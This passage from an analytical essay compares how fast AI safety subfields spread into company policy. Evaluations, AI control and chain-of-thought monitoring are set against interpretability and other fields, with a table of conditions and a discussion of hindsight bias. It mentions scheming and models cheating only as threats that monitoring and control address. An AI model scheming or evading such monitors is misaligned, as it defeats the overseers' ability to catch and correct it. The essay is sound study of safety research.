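The other two fields depended less on this luck. ARC tested GPT-4 and Redwood published its first control paper before o1 existed. Both fields still benefited from commercial progress, because evaluators needed models that could attempt long tasks and control researchers needed models that could write useful code. But researchers in the slower fields also had access to stronger models.

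### Money, people and a growing field

Another possibility is that these subfields spread because well-funded organisations were already looking for projects. Redwood's history partly supports this. It started its first large project in mid-2021 with about six staff and planned to double its technical staff every six months. Money was available, talented people wanted to work on AI safety, and its leaders thought they could manage a large research group.

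At that rate, Redwood would have had nearly 200 technical staff by the start of 2024. Instead, it reached about 20 people in 2022, including interns, and had four full-time staff when it wrote the control paper. Its projects on adversarial training and interpretability had gone worse than hoped, and many people had left. Greenblatt thinks the control project moved quickly partly because a few people took responsibility for all of it.

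Funding seems to have helped Redwood survive its unsuccessful projects and try another subject. But it didn't determine which project would succeed, because Redwood had also put money and staff into interpretability.

The growth of AI safety as a whole explains the difference between fields even less well. Gleave describes an "explosion of interest" after ChatGPT, and the alignment workshop he opened in December 2025 had more than 300 participants. This growth probably helped almost every kind of safety research attract people and attention. Interpretability gained hundreds of researchers, while control entered company policy when very few people were working on it.

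However, growth makes comparisons across decades unfair. A method proposed in 2023 had capable models, interested journalists and worried governments from the start, while one proposed in 2013 had none of these. Some of the apparent advantage of evaluations or control may come from starting later.

### Three winners chosen in hindsight

The three fast fields weren't the obvious favourites beforehand. When *Big Picture AI Safety* asked which research would reduce existential risk most, six experts chose mechanistic interpretability, though two were negative about it. Four chose evaluations of a model's outward behaviour, some of whom included overseeing written reasoning. Two were interested in control. One was Greenblatt himself, and the other mainly wanted research on switching off a rogue system.

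These answers were about importance, not speed, so they weren't failed forecasts of adoption. But they show how easily someone in early 2024 could have written a report about the promising rise of interpretability. Choosing fields after they succeed makes it easy to find a reason for their success.

Three subfields that spread quickly can share an advantage just by chance. This example uses invented numbers. Suppose AI safety has 20 subfields, and each independently has a 15% chance of spreading quickly. On average, three will do so without any common cause. Now suppose that half of all subfields have a particular advantage, such as government support. The chance that three subfields chosen at random all have it is one in eight. If someone checks four unrelated advantages, each equally common, the chance that all three subfields share at least one is about 41% (1 − 0.875^4).

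The three cases also overlap, so they provide less evidence than three independent successes would. Control and CoT monitoring entered company policy through the same section of Google DeepMind's framework, on the same day. Control systems often use CoT monitors, and Korbak worked on both. Several experts in the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews complained that people in the field deferred too much to a small group of leaders. If a few influential people recommended all three methods, companies may have been responding partly to those people.

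Measuring maturity by adoption also makes methods that companies find convenient look mature almost by definition, because one of the milestones is entry into a company policy. A ranking based on scientific understanding might place interpretability much higher.

### The explanations compared across six fields

The ratings below are judgements based on this history, and another reader could reasonably rate several conditions differently. They describe how strongly each condition was present, regardless of its effect.

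| Condition | Capability evaluations | AI control | CoT monitoring | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, useful tests on existing models | Strong | Strong | Strong from late 2024 | Weak until about 2025 | Partial | Weak |
| Precise threat model | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Agreement that the threat is likely | Partial | Weak | Strong for cheating | Weak for deception | Partial | Weak |
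| Company willingness to use the method | Strong, except when it requires a pause | Weak in 2023, strong by 2026 | Strong, but can reverse | Mostly for research | Mostly for research, then reduced | Weak |
| Policy pull | Strong | Weak at first | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Commercial models supplied what researchers needed | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Organisations and funding in place | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong until 2024 | Strong until 2024 |

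The clearest difference between the fast and slow fields is that the fast ones could run quick, useful tests on existing models. Such tests look necessary for this kind of rapid adoption. A method that companies can use with few resources also looks necessary, but partly because of how the milestones define success. Chain-of-thought monitoring also needed models that reason in readable text.

Demand from policymakers seems to help, especially in spreading a method beyond the first few companies, but control and CoT monitoring entered company policy without much of it. A precise threat model and an established organisation probably help too. Prior agreement that a threat is likely doesn't seem necessary, since control spread while people were still arguing about how likely scheming was. The growth of the whole field doesn't explain why these three subfields matured faster than the others.

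Six cases can't show how much each condition contributed, or whether any combination guarantees success. The fast fields all had both useful tests and methods that companies could use with few resources, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It also can't show what government pressure does alone, because no field in it had strong government pressure but poor tests.

Pragmatic interpretability offers a fairer test because its outcome isn't yet known. Nanda's team has adopted the quick feedback that it lacked in early 2024, and no law requires companies to use its methods. If companies regularly use those methods in release decisions by the end of 2028, the quick-feedback explanation will be stronger. If the methods produce good results in experiments but companies don't use them, cost and company demand will look more important.
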